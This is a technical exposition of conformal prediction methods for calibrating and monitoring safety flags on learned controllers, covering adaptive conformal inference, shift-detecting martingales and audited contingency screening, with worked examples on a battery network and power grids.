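A calibrated margin can make a controller dangerous. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a quantity x must not fall below zero. The model has the effect of the control backwards, so an input predicted to raise x actually lowers it. The original controller happens to raise x and is always safe. An engineer calibrates a margin from the model's error in those safe runs and builds it into a new controller, which therefore pushes harder in the direction that is safe according to the model. With the values in the example, every run of the new controller is unsafe, and the model error exceeds the calibrated margin every time.

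Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, avoid this by changing the controller in stages. At each stage they run the current controller many times and find the error margin q that it needs. They then assume a limit on how strongly the surroundings respond, so that changing the control inputs by an amount d changes other agents' paths by at most b·d. The next controller must use a margin of at least

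q + b·d.

The size of the change d depends on the new margin, and the new margin depends on d. If a change of one unit in the margin can raise the errors by at most κ, and κ is below 1, the equation has a simple solution. When the measured margin q is smaller than the current margin r, the next one is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a test with simulated quadcopters, the first margin was 8 metres, the measured one was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or about 3.82 metres. After a few more stages the margin settled near 1 metre, and the vehicle made better progress towards its goal. The proof that the margin settles requires κ below one-third, so it does not guarantee the result seen in this test. The proof of safety at each stage requires only κ below 1.

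The test with a car and a pedestrian shows more clearly why the correction matters. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but the prediction model did not account for this. With a 90% target and 1,000 runs per stage, the method kept its coverage, and the margin settled near 0.78. With recalibration at every stage but no allowance for the next change in the controller, coverage fell almost to zero in the early stages. Calibrating only once gave a margin of about 0.54, and coverage also collapsed. In the quadcopter test, no method had any collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other vehicles had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so a new controller hardly changed their behaviour.

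The method needs a safe starting margin, a limit on how much the surroundings respond, and many runs. At one run a day, collecting 1,000 runs for each update takes nearly three years, although the exact calculation described earlier would need far fewer runs than the method's formula, which relies on Hoeffding's inequality. The calculated limit on the response can also grow exponentially with the length of a run. If small differences doubled every ten quarter-hours, they would be nearly 800 times larger by the end of a day. The 2026 paper suggests estimating the limit from data instead, which somewhat lowers confidence in the result.

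### Who could know the shift in a control room

Each correction requires a fact about the future that can't be learned from the calibration scores. An operator can choose between the corrections by asking who would provide each fact and what evidence they would have.

| Correction | What somebody must know | Who might know it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted threshold | How much more often each kind of day will occur | Weather and load forecasters, for conditions already on record |
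| Total-variation or chi-squared allowance | A limit on the change in the score distribution | Nobody directly, though past years give a rough idea |
| Lévy–Prokhorov allowance | The largest routine change in a score, and the share of exceptions | Instrument technicians for the first, nobody for the second |
| Conformal policy control | How likely each controller is to choose each action | The team that trained the controllers |
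| Staged updates with a larger margin | How strongly the network responds to a change in control | Network planners for cables, but not for customers' own batteries |

The person should state the distance before anyone sees the resulting threshold, so that nobody is tempted to pick 0.03 because 0.05 would make the flag impossible. The engineer can also test the distance on past data by treating last summer as the future, correcting a threshold from earlier data, and counting the errors over that summer.

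Some knowledge about a shift is better used to simulate it than to correct the threshold. If a planner knows that corrosion has raised a feeder's impedance by 10% to 30%, the engineer can simulate days across that range and calibrate on them. The simulated days represent the actual change, whereas a bound on the distance between the old and new distributions would also cover many changes that corrosion can't cause.

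If nobody can justify an estimate or bound for the size of the shift, correcting the threshold only replaces the unsupported assumption of exchangeability with an unsupported assumption about the shift's size. The operator then has to learn about the change from outcomes as they arrive, as adaptive conformal inference does.

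## Updating the threshold online when conditions drift

An operator who can't predict how the battery network will change can still check the forecasts against what happens. If the flag compares a five-minute voltage forecast plus an error margin with the limit, a meter shows five minutes later how far off the forecast was. Online methods use each new error to adjust the margin while the network is running. They count exceedances, steps where the voltage exceeds the forecast by more than the margin.

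### A window of recent errors

The simplest online method is a sliding window. After every step, the software adds the newest error to the calibration set, drops the oldest and recalculates the margin. This can follow slow drift but lags after an abrupt change. Suppose the window holds 100 errors, the target is 5%, and a newly closed switch makes every forecast error larger than any in the window. The margin is the fifth-largest error in the window, so the next five steps are all exceedances. Once the window contains m new errors (five or more), the chance that the next step is an exceedance is 5/(m + 1), if the new errors are exchangeable with one another. That chance is 45% after ten steps and 10% after fifty. About 20 of the first 100 steps are exceedances, instead of five.

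A window of 19 errors would cut this to about eight. But the margin would then be the largest of those 19 errors, so it would fluctuate even in stable conditions.

Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, present EnbPI, a method that uses a sliding window and needs no data set aside for calibration. EnbPI trains many copies of the forecasting model, each on a random resample of the training record that leaves out about 37% of the cases. For each case, it averages the forecasts of the models trained without that case and records the error of the average. These errors form the first calibration set. During operation, EnbPI replaces old errors with new ones but does not retrain the models.

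EnbPI does not need exchangeability, but its guarantee is approximate and holds only under certain conditions. According to Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, the errors must be stationary and their dependence on the past must fade quickly enough. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) adds that the model must approach the true relation between inputs and outcome as data accumulate. Corroding cables make the errors non-stationary, and a frozen model doesn't learn from new data, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an ageing network, though the window may still work in practice.

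*Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) reports that when the frozen models go out of date, a short window can still restore coverage, but only by widening the intervals. For the flag, this means a larger margin and more false alarms. EnbPI also uses one margin for all conditions at a given time. Its successor, SPCI, varies the margin by learning to predict the size of the next error.

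### The ACI update and its bound

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts the level at which it reads the margin from the calibration errors. At step t, the margin is the 1 − αₜ quantile of those errors. After the outcome, the rule of Gibbs and Candès sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate and γ is the step size. They used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With these values, each exceedance lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each step without one raises αₜ by 0.0005. Nine good steps therefore cancel one exceedance, and αₜ holds steady only if exceedances make up a tenth of all steps.

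The long-run guarantee follows partly from the fact that αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When αₜ is below 0, the margin is infinite, so an exceedance is impossible and αₜ rises. When αₜ is above 1, every step counts as an exceedance, so αₜ falls. Each step changes αₜ by less than γ, so αₜ can't go below 0 or above 1 by more than that.

The other is that the updates add up. After T steps,

αᴛ₊₁ = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of exceedances),

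and rearranging gives

exceedance rate − α = (α₁ − αᴛ₊₁) / (γT).

The numerator is bounded and the denominator keeps growing, so the exceedance rate approaches α. The size of the deviation is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The derivation uses no probabilities at all, so it holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary chooses.

The bound shrinks slowly. With α₁ = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it equals 181/T, which allows a deviation of 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps. It falls to one point after 18,100 steps, which takes about 63 days at five-minute intervals or nearly 50 years at one run a day.

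Operators worry mainly about too many exceedances, and the same equation gives a tighter limit on the excess. Since αᴛ₊₁ is at least −γ, the excess is at most 0.105/(0.005T), or 21/T. The rate is therefore at most 2.1 percentage points too high after 1,000 steps and one point too high after 2,100 steps, about a week. The larger limit applies when the rate is too low, which causes false alarms rather than making the system less safe.

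Those 21 excess exceedances can all come at once. If an abrupt change makes every error larger than any in the calibration set, and the new errors aren't added to that set, 23 consecutive exceedances can pass before αₜ drops below zero and the margin becomes infinite. That is nearly two hours at five-minute intervals, or more than three weeks at one run a day. If a calm season had already raised αₜ to 0.4, the same drop would take 89 exceedances. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the 23 to three, but then three exceedances in a row by chance would also make the margin infinite and raise the flag needlessly.

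Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage on these four stocks varied no more than chance would explain. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over windows of 500 trading days, and 23 extra exceedances in a row would lower a window's coverage by only 4.6 percentage points.

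### Reaching the right average in the wrong way

A rule that ignores the data can also meet a long-run target for the exceedance rate. Suppose that in every ten steps, the flag is up for the first nine and down on the tenth. If an infinite margin counts as covering the outcome and the tenth step always counts as an exceedance, the rate is exactly 10%, but the flag is useless because it doesn't depend on the forecast.

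Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discuss a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that ACI might swing αₜ between far too high and far too low. This does happen if the calibration set is fixed and every new error is larger than all the old ones. After the first 23 exceedances, the margin is infinite until αₜ rises enough to make it finite, and the next error then exceeds it. From then on, the margin is infinite for nine steps out of ten and too small on the tenth. A sliding window avoids this by adding new errors to the calibration set.

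The average also doesn't depend on when exceedances occur. If ten quiet hours at night (120 steps) pass without an exceedance, αₜ rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The margin is then narrower at the start of the evening peak, when the voltage is most likely to leave its band. At five-minute intervals, a 10% target allows about 10,500 exceedances a year, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many fall in the evening.

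### Regret and faster adaptation

Regret guarantees can rule out persistent swings. They compare the rule's total loss with that of the best fixed level in hindsight, using a loss that penalises levels for being too high or too low. Let βₜ be the highest level that would have avoided an exceedance at step t. The loss at that step is (1 − α)(αₜ − βₜ) if αₜ was above βₜ, and α(βₜ − αₜ) if it was below.

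Suppose βₜ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 10%. A steady level of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.045 per step. Alternating between nine steps at level 0 and one at level 1 gives the same exceedance rate but an average loss of 0.09. The alternating rule's regret grows by an average of 0.045 per step. A rule with a good regret guarantee cannot keep accumulating regret at that rate for long.

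DtACI, from the 2023 paper by Gibbs and Candès, has small regret over every stretch of a given length, not just over the whole record. It runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes. After each outcome, it reduces the weight of copies with larger losses and spreads a small share of the total weight evenly over all copies so that none drops out for good. It then draws a copy at random according to the weights and uses that copy's level for the next step. When conditions change abruptly, copies with large step sizes can quickly gain weight. Gibbs and Candès tested DtACI on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts and found no sign of the swings that Bastani and colleagues had warned about.

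Small regret means only that a rule does nearly as well as the best fixed level, so it doesn't limit failures. If no fixed level would have worked well during a storm, a rule can match the best one and still leave the network badly protected.

Conformal PID control, a 2023 method, avoids infinite margins by building on quantile tracking, which updates the margin itself instead of αₜ. If each exceedance raises the margin by 0.0009 per unit and each good step lowers it by 0.0001, the target exceedance rate is again 10%. If the network suddenly needs a margin of 0.018 instead of 0.012, seven exceedances in a row raise it far enough. The right step size now depends on the units of the errors, so an engineer has to choose it for each network or scale it to the largest recent error.

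Calibration errors can also go stale. After a change, the window still contains errors from forecasts made before the model had learned the new conditions. These errors are larger than the updated model's would be, so they keep the margin too wide. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026, first posted in 2025) recalculate every error in the window whenever new data arrive. For each case, they use the forecast the current model would make if trained without that case. For certain regression models, a formula gives all these forecasts without refitting.

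They simulated two systems that changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 steps, with a 90% target and 50 repetitions. The table compares the same regression model and ACI update with and without the adjustment.

| | Coverage, errors left as they were | Average width | Coverage, errors recalculated | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 95.5% | 4.13 | 90.5% | 2.89 |
| Nonlinear system | 93.7% | 2.63 | 90.3% | 2.13 |

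The intervals were 30% and 19% narrower. On Elec2, a record of electricity prices, coverage was also steadier than with the methods that leave old errors unchanged. But the adjustment can't help until the new conditions have produced data, and its long-run guarantee is the same as ACI's. It also needs a model with the right kind of formula, such as kernel ridge regression, so it wouldn't work directly with the battery network's neural networks.

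### Tests on French electricity prices

*Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran et al., 2022) examines how much ACI widens intervals when conditions are stable. With exchangeable, normally distributed errors and a target miscoverage of 1%, a step size of 0.05 makes the intervals 3.4% wider on average, if the quantiles are known exactly. This widening is small compared with the loss of coverage that adaptation can prevent. In an example with strongly dependent errors and a target coverage of 90%, a sliding window alone covered 72.6% of 500 points, and many of its misses were consecutive. Adding the ACI update with a step size of 0.01 raised coverage to 90%.

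They also simulated series with increasingly persistent noise. EnbPI lost coverage as the dependence grew, and a plain sliding window lost coverage when the dependence was strongest. ACI kept its coverage if the step size was well chosen. To avoid that choice, their method, AgACI, runs 30 versions of ACI with different step sizes and averages their intervals, giving more weight to those that have done well. Its coverage was at least 89.8% in every setting. Picking the step size with the best past results did not work, because one that had done well by luck tended to do worse afterwards. Gibbs and Candès point out that AgACI gives old results as much weight as recent ones, so it can react slowly to an abrupt change.

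The main test used hourly French electricity prices from 2016 to 2019. A separate model for each hour of the day predicted that hour's price on each day of 2019, using the previous day's prices, the prices from a week earlier and forecast consumption. The models were trained on a year and a half of data, and the next year and a half was used for calibration. Prices had reached about €800 per megawatt-hour in autumn 2016 but averaged about €40 in 2019, with few peaks.

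Thresholds set using both the calmer and the wilder years were therefore too cautious for 2019. A fixed calibration set and EnbPI both covered more prices than intended. A sliding window did too, but less than the fixed set, because it gradually dropped the old peaks. ACI gave the narrowest intervals with adequate coverage at step sizes of 0.01 and 0.05, and AgACI's were slightly wider. On the battery network, the equivalent benefit would be fewer false alarms after a calm spell. The test provides little evidence about the opposite case, in which a calm calibration period comes before a wild year.

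### Online updates inside a controller

Several groups have built ACI into controllers that act on its margins. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues did this in 2023 for motion planning among moving agents, placing the margin around the other agents' predicted paths. Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues presented in 2024, replaces the count of exceedances with a user-defined loss and tunes one parameter to keep the average loss within a limit.

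Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, want to limit both how often and how badly a system breaks a constraint. They object that ordinary ACI reacts the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. Their controller learns to predict how much safety margin each action will leave and considers only actions whose predicted margin is at least the current error bound, so it can break the constraint only when the prediction is wrong by more than that bound.

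In the update, they replace errₜ with

errₜ(1 + βc),

where c is the severity of the violation, from 0 to 1, and β is a weight that the engineer chooses. With β = 4, an exceedance that causes a violation of severity 0.5 counts as three. In the long run, violations occur on at most a share α of steps, and their average severity over all steps is at most α/β.

The proof assumes that an action with enough predicted margin always exists. Wu and colleagues suggest guaranteeing this with a recovery action such as emergency braking or hovering. The battery network may not have such an action. If the batteries are empty at the evening peak, even the optimiser may be unable to keep the voltage in its band.

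They tested the method on four simulated systems, with goals chosen to conflict with the constraints. Without an error bound, constraint violations were very frequent on all four. The table gives results for one of them, MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to drive out of a valley. Lower task costs are better.

| Target α | Violations, ACI | Violations, conformal PID | Violations, cost-aware ACI | Task cost, ACI | Task cost, cost-aware ACI |
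|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.37% | 22.77% | 4.85% | −2.17 | −2.02 |
| 10% | 5.98% | 5.90% | 1.53% | −2.06 | −1.91 |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.71% | 0.30% | −1.94 | −1.88 |

At the same target, cost-aware ACI had far fewer violations than ordinary ACI and a slightly worse task cost. But it is also more cautious at that target, because severe violations use up its allowance faster. Ordinary ACI with a 1% target had fewer violations, lower average severity and a slightly better task cost than cost-aware ACI with a 10% target. On this system, an engineer could have done as well by using ordinary ACI with a stricter target. The better argument for weighting by severity is that the rule recovers faster after a serious violation. In one example with changing dynamics, the cost-aware controller broke the constraint once, while ordinary ACI broke it ten times.

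### When the fallback hides the outcome

All these updates depend on whether the last decision was an error. With a forecast margin, this can usually be checked, because the meter measures the voltage whichever controller set the batteries. But after the optimiser takes over, the errors come from voltage forecasts under the optimiser's settings, and the model may be less accurate under the learned controller's settings.

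A flag calibrated on the outcomes of whole runs has a worse problem. If the optimiser takes over at noon and the voltage stays in its band, nobody knows whether the learned controller would have failed had it kept running.

Guessing the missing outcomes can push the threshold too low or too high. Suppose ACI is meant to hold the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the engineer records every flagged day as a prevented failure. The record then contains no false alarms, so ACI keeps lowering the threshold until every day is flagged. If the engineer instead records every flag as a false alarm, ACI holds the total share of flagged days at 5%. During a month in which the controller would fail every day, ACI would raise the threshold until most of those failures went unflagged.

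One error rate, unflagged failures as a share of all runs, is still fully observable, because a flagged run can't be an unflagged failure and the outcome of every other run is known. But with the earlier target of one unflagged failure in 20,000 runs, ACI would need about 20,000 runs without another to offset a single unflagged failure, or about 55 years at one run a day.

### Learning from partial feedback

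If outcomes are missing at random, the threshold update can be corrected for the gaps. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) skip the update when the outcome is missing and otherwise divide it by the probability of observing an outcome. If outcomes are observed on a tenth of steps, each update is multiplied by ten, so the average update is the same as with complete records. In a test on Amazon's share price, with a 90% coverage target and a tenth of the outcomes visible, small and medium step sizes kept coverage near the target. The largest step size produced much wider intervals.

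Zhao and colleagues state their long-run bound as if it held for every sequence. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes it more cautiously as a guarantee on expected coverage. The weaker version is easier to defend because an unlucky run of unseen errors, however long, leaves the margin unchanged. In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) extend the approach to include prior knowledge and combine long-term coverage with a regret guarantee.

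Zhao and colleagues used their update in a robot that asks a person for help when its uncertainty is high. In one task, a robot arm wiped a line with a sponge, and the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. The robot asked for help more often than one that relied on disagreement between neural networks, and it learned the new motion faster. The person's takeover provides the missing outcome, because the person's action is what the robot was trying to predict, whereas the optimiser's takeover doesn't reveal whether the learned controller would have failed.

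Two other papers address incomplete or unreliable feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) handles cases in which the true answer is visible only if the prediction set contains it and, unlike earlier methods, doesn't assume i.i.d. data. In this setting the system still always learns whether its prediction set was right, but after a takeover an operator doesn't learn whether the flag was right. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) covers reports of success or error that may be wrong, as when a faulty voltage sensor makes a failing day look good.

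Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that never sees the outcomes of its own predictions. At each step, it either makes a prediction or asks for the true answer, for example from a human expert. It asks at random, and each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have performed. The expected fraction of steps on which it asks is T^(−1/3) over T steps, which is 10% for 1,000 steps and 1% for a million. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing more cleverly when to ask can't improve the worst-case guarantee.

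That guarantee is weak unless the record is very long. With 20 candidate thresholds, the regret bound allows expected coverage to fall short by up to 45 percentage points over 1,000 steps and up to 4.5 points over a million steps, which take nine and a half years at five minutes per step.

The random queries suggest that the battery network's operator would have to let the learned controller continue on a few flagged days, chosen at random. If the optimiser takes over on every flagged day, the probability of seeing the learned controller's outcome on such a day is zero, and weighting cannot make up for that. In the earlier example with about 19 flags a year, letting the controller continue on one flagged day in twenty would cause roughly one extra failure in 58 years, but it would reveal only about one outcome a year.

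## Detecting an expired calibration and recalibrating on audited cases

Online updates depend on frequent outcomes, but the scores are available every day, so an engineer can monitor them for signs that they no longer resemble the calibration scores. A conformal test martingale tracks the winnings from a series of imaginary bets against exchangeability. If the winnings grow far larger than luck would explain, the calibration has probably expired. To recalibrate, the engineer needs new cases with known outcomes, which random audits can sometimes supply.

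### Betting against exchangeability

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each day, the monitoring software calculates a p-value, the share of scores so far, including today's, that are at least as high as today's. If the days are exchangeable and no scores tie, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The software then multiplies the wealth by f(p), where f is a betting function chosen in advance. The bet is fair if f averages 1 over evenly spread p-values.

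Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a classic choice, the power martingale, which uses f(p) = εp^(ε−1). With ε = 0.5, this is

f(p) = 0.5 / √p.

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of ever raising a false alarm. For δ = 1%, the threshold is 100, so those three days would be enough. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to δ, because fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above its starting value of 1, even if the bettor stops on reaching 1/δ. If the chance of reaching 1/δ were greater than δ, the expected wealth would be greater than δ × 1/δ = 1.

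The bound covers the monitor's whole life. By contrast, an alarm that went off whenever a day's p-value was at or below 1% would have about a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the bound for any betting functions that average at most 1 and never increase with the p-value. One of their examples is (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2). With λ = 0.5, it multiplies the wealth by between 0.67 and 1.33 each day, so an alarm takes at least 17 days, but a run of ordinary days reduces the wealth less.

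Hot days come in runs, so a martingale computed from the battery network's raw scores could raise an alarm every summer even when nothing is wrong. Forecast errors are usually a better input because they depend less on the weather.

### Why the alarm can come late

With the bet 0.5/√p, the bettor's wealth typically shrinks by about 18% a day while the days are exchangeable. After 90 such days, a starting wealth of 1 has fallen to about 0.00000003, and reaching 100 takes 14 p-values of 0.01 instead of three.

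Adding new days to the reference set can also hide the change. Suppose the set holds 50 days when the network changes, and every new score then falls in the upper half of the old scores. If the new scores were compared only with the old ones, their p-values would be spread between 0 and 0.5, and a wealth of 1 would typically grow to 100 in about 30 days. But because each new day joins the set, later scores are compared partly with other high scores. The wealth typically peaks at about 6 after about 28 days and then falls, so the alarm may never go off.

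If the change is present from the first day of deployment, the days are exchangeable with one another, so a martingale without older reference data cannot detect it, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out. When the change came early in deployment, only a small fraction of the simulated martingales detected a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

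Keeping the reference set fixed prevents new days from diluting it but makes the p-values dependent. If the 19 calibration days happened to have low scores, every later day will tend to look suspicious. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that the false-alarm bound may not hold for p-values from a fixed split.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate exactly how strong this dependence is. With n calibration days, a new score can fall into any of n + 1 positions among them. If j of the first t − 1 new scores fell into a given position, the chance that the next one does too is

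(1 + j) / (n + t).

With one score from each of 19 calibration days, the first new score exceeds all 19 with probability 1/20. If it does, the second does so with probability 2/21, and if both do, the third does so with probability 3/22. The probability of three in a row is therefore 1/1,540, about five times what it would be if the p-values were independent. Kuang and Xia's martingale sets its payoffs using these corrected probabilities, which restores the bound on false alarms.

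A different correction comes from Shaer and colleagues, whose conditional conformal martingales Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe and improve. It puts an error margin around the distribution of the calibration scores and charges every bet a tax in proportion to that margin. A bet on rising scores then gains on average only if the new scores' average rank is above the middle by more than the margin. With 99 calibration days and 95% confidence, the margin is

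√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 99)) ≈ 0.136.

If the scores are normally distributed and their mean rises by less than about half a standard deviation, the bettor has no expected gain, however long the monitor runs. With 1,000 calibration cases, this limit is about 0.15 standard deviations. The false-alarm bound applies only if the margin holds for the calibration set in use. If the betting threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and the margin has a 5% chance of being wrong, the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

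Conditional martingales still lose wealth while nothing changes. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with a reference set of 1,000 cases, the mean score rose by one standard deviation. The median detection delay was 24 steps when the change came immediately and 216 steps when it came after 4,000 ordinary cases. Their remedy divides the initial wealth among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor keeps its share unbet until then, so the one that starts just after the change has lost nothing. The bound on false alarms still holds because the shares add up to 1.

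They also tested the method on a stream of photographs that switched abruptly from clean to corrupted after 8,000 images. With 1,000 reference images, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier conditional martingale. Liu and colleagues prove that any monitor limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm must react more slowly to later changes, although the delay need grow only with the logarithm of the time before the change.

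### Changes that these monitors can miss

A monitor that bets on the average rank gets no signal if the scores spread out evenly in both directions. If the standard deviation of normally distributed good-day scores rose by half while their mean stayed the same, the flag's false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 14%, but the average rank would not change. Kuang and Xia therefore add a second martingale that bets on how far scores are from the middle, and split the initial wealth between the two. The combined monitor detected symmetric changes that the conditional martingale had almost no chance of detecting within the test period. Their first martingale, which bets on the average rank, was also faster than the conditional martingale in all the synthetic tests designed by Shaer and colleagues.

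A small calibration set limits how reliably any such monitor can detect a change. Kuang and Xia prove that the number of calibration cases limits the power of any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution. Even if unlimited new days revealed the new distribution exactly, the few calibration days would be the only evidence that the old one was different. With 19 calibration days and a 1% false-alarm limit, no such method could detect a rise of half a standard deviation in normally distributed scores more than about 44% of the time. With 90 calibration days, the maximum is about 99%.

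### Telling harmless changes from harmful ones

The martingale detects shifts in the overall distribution of scores, so neither an alarm nor its absence shows whether the controller is failing. A new housing estate can trigger an alarm even if the learned controller still works well. If the five neural networks' outputs start to agree closely on days when the controller fails, the martingale raises no alarm, because failures are too rare to change the overall distribution.

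*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to ignore changes that a model can adapt to. It runs two martingales, one that tracks only the inputs, such as load and weather, and one that tracks the model's errors and therefore requires the outcomes. When the first detects a change, the system trains a classifier to tell the new conditions from the old ones and uses it to estimate weights for the calibration cases, as in weighted conformal prediction. The second martingale then uses weighted p-values and grows only if reweighting fails to account for the errors.

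| Input martingale | Error martingale | Likely explanation | Example on the battery network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | New mix of familiar conditions | More heatwave days than usual |
| Alarm | Alarm | Conditions too different for reweighting | The first days above 40°C |
| Quiet | Alarm | Same conditions, different outcomes | Corroded connectors |

In a test on medical spending data, the mix of patients changed after 500 of 3,000 cases. Coverage stayed at or above its 90% target, so no alarm was needed, but the standard martingale raised one. The weighted martingale did not, and its prediction intervals became narrower. In a test on brightened images, the weighted martingale raised an alarm when the corruption was severe, but not when it was mild or moderate. The standard martingale raised an alarm even when the corruption was mild.

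Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly the system detects a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They compared it with a test from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which monitors the error rate directly. Both had a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | Average delay, WATCH | Average delay, error-rate test |
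|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle hire | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

The weighted martingales prevented unnecessary alarms and were just as fast at detection as the standard ones. A delay of 116 cases is less than ten hours for voltage forecasts at five-minute intervals, but nearly four months for a score that becomes available once a day.

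An operator who can accept occasional false alarms may get a faster warning from the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one. In the same tests, it cut WATCH's average delays to between 102 and 156 cases. It was set to allow one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average, or about one every 69 days if a case arrives every five minutes.

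The method's general theorem lets a new case depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper lacked this necessary assumption, which Prinster and colleagues have since added. They say that the correction does not affect their practical tests, which assume independent cases. Both assumptions are a problem for controllers. On the battery network, for example, tonight's charge depends on what the controller did this afternoon, so the cases are not independent and their order matters. The estimated weights are also part of the hypothesis under test, so an alarm may mean only that the classifier estimated them badly.

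Monitoring different parts of a system can also help identify the cause of a shift. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo et al., 2024) simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to stay on the runway centreline. One monitor tracked the camera images and another tracked the perception model's outputs. Noise in the images indicated a failing sensor, which needs replacing, while changed outputs indicated a new airport, which calls for more training data.

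Each monitor trains a neural network to tell recent data from older data and bets that the network will guess right more than half the time. This method detected the failing sensor after 14.92 steps on average, compared with 38.10 for a standard conformal martingale, and the new airport after 21.73 steps, compared with 62.80. An alarm requires at least 13 correct guesses in a row at the settings used, so the average of 14.92 steps was close to the fastest possible. Each monitor has a 1% false-alarm limit, so the limit for the pair is 2%.

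*Testing for concept shift online* (2020) splits a martingale according to the outcomes instead. One part ranks each case only against earlier cases with the same outcome, and the other tracks how often each outcome occurs. On the battery network, the first part could in principle detect that failing days now have lower scores, but only after several recent failures, when the operator would already know that something was wrong.

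### Auditing a random sample

None of these monitors provides the new calibration cases. Hennhöfer and colleagues treat the response to an alarm, such as retraining or recalibrating, as a separate decision. A random audit provides the new cases by checking a sample of current cases with a slower method that gives the true answer.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) does this for long-distance power transmission grids. Operators require these grids to survive the loss of any one line, a rule known as N-1. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them. Checking the rule fully requires calculating the flows and voltages on the whole grid for every possible outage. A fast linear approximation can show which outages look harmless, but it is least reliable when a controller moves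 the grid into unfamiliar conditions.

The method treats each operating point that the controller proposes as a separate problem:

1. Calculate a cheap score for every possible outage, using the linear approximation to estimate the worst overload it would cause.
2. Pick a random sample of outages without regard to their scores, and run the full calculation on each.
3. Start with a low threshold on the score. Among the audited outages at or below it, count how many cause an overload, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the true share.
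4. If the limit is within the permitted share, raise the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and keep the last one that passed.
5. Run the full calculation on every outage above that threshold, and skip the rest.

Most of the tests allow up to 15% of the outages at or below the threshold to cause violations, with 90% confidence. Suppose a grid has 300 possible outages and the audit covers 60 of them. At one threshold, 200 outages score at or below it, including 40 from the audit, and none of the 40 causes an overload. The upper confidence limit on the share of overloads is 5.6%, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, 50 audited outages score at or below it and four of them cause overloads. The observed share is 8%, but the confidence limit is just over 15%, so the test stops. The operator keeps the first threshold, checks the 80 unaudited outages above it,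 and skips the other 160. Including the audit, this takes 140 full calculations instead of 300.

The guarantee applies to all 200 outages at or below the threshold. If 15% of them (30) caused overloads, all 30 could be among the 160 that nobody checked. The limit for the skipped outages alone is therefore 30/160, or 18.75%.

Stopping at the first failure keeps the chance of error from growing with the number of tests. The method can only choose a bad threshold if it wrongly passes the lowest bad one, which happens with probability at most 10%.

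The guarantee makes no assumption about how the grid or the controller has changed, because the audited outages are a random sample of the outages the operator wants to skip, at the same operating point. If the score is poor, low-scoring outages that cause overloads also turn up in the audit, so the guarantee still holds but the operator has to run more full checks.

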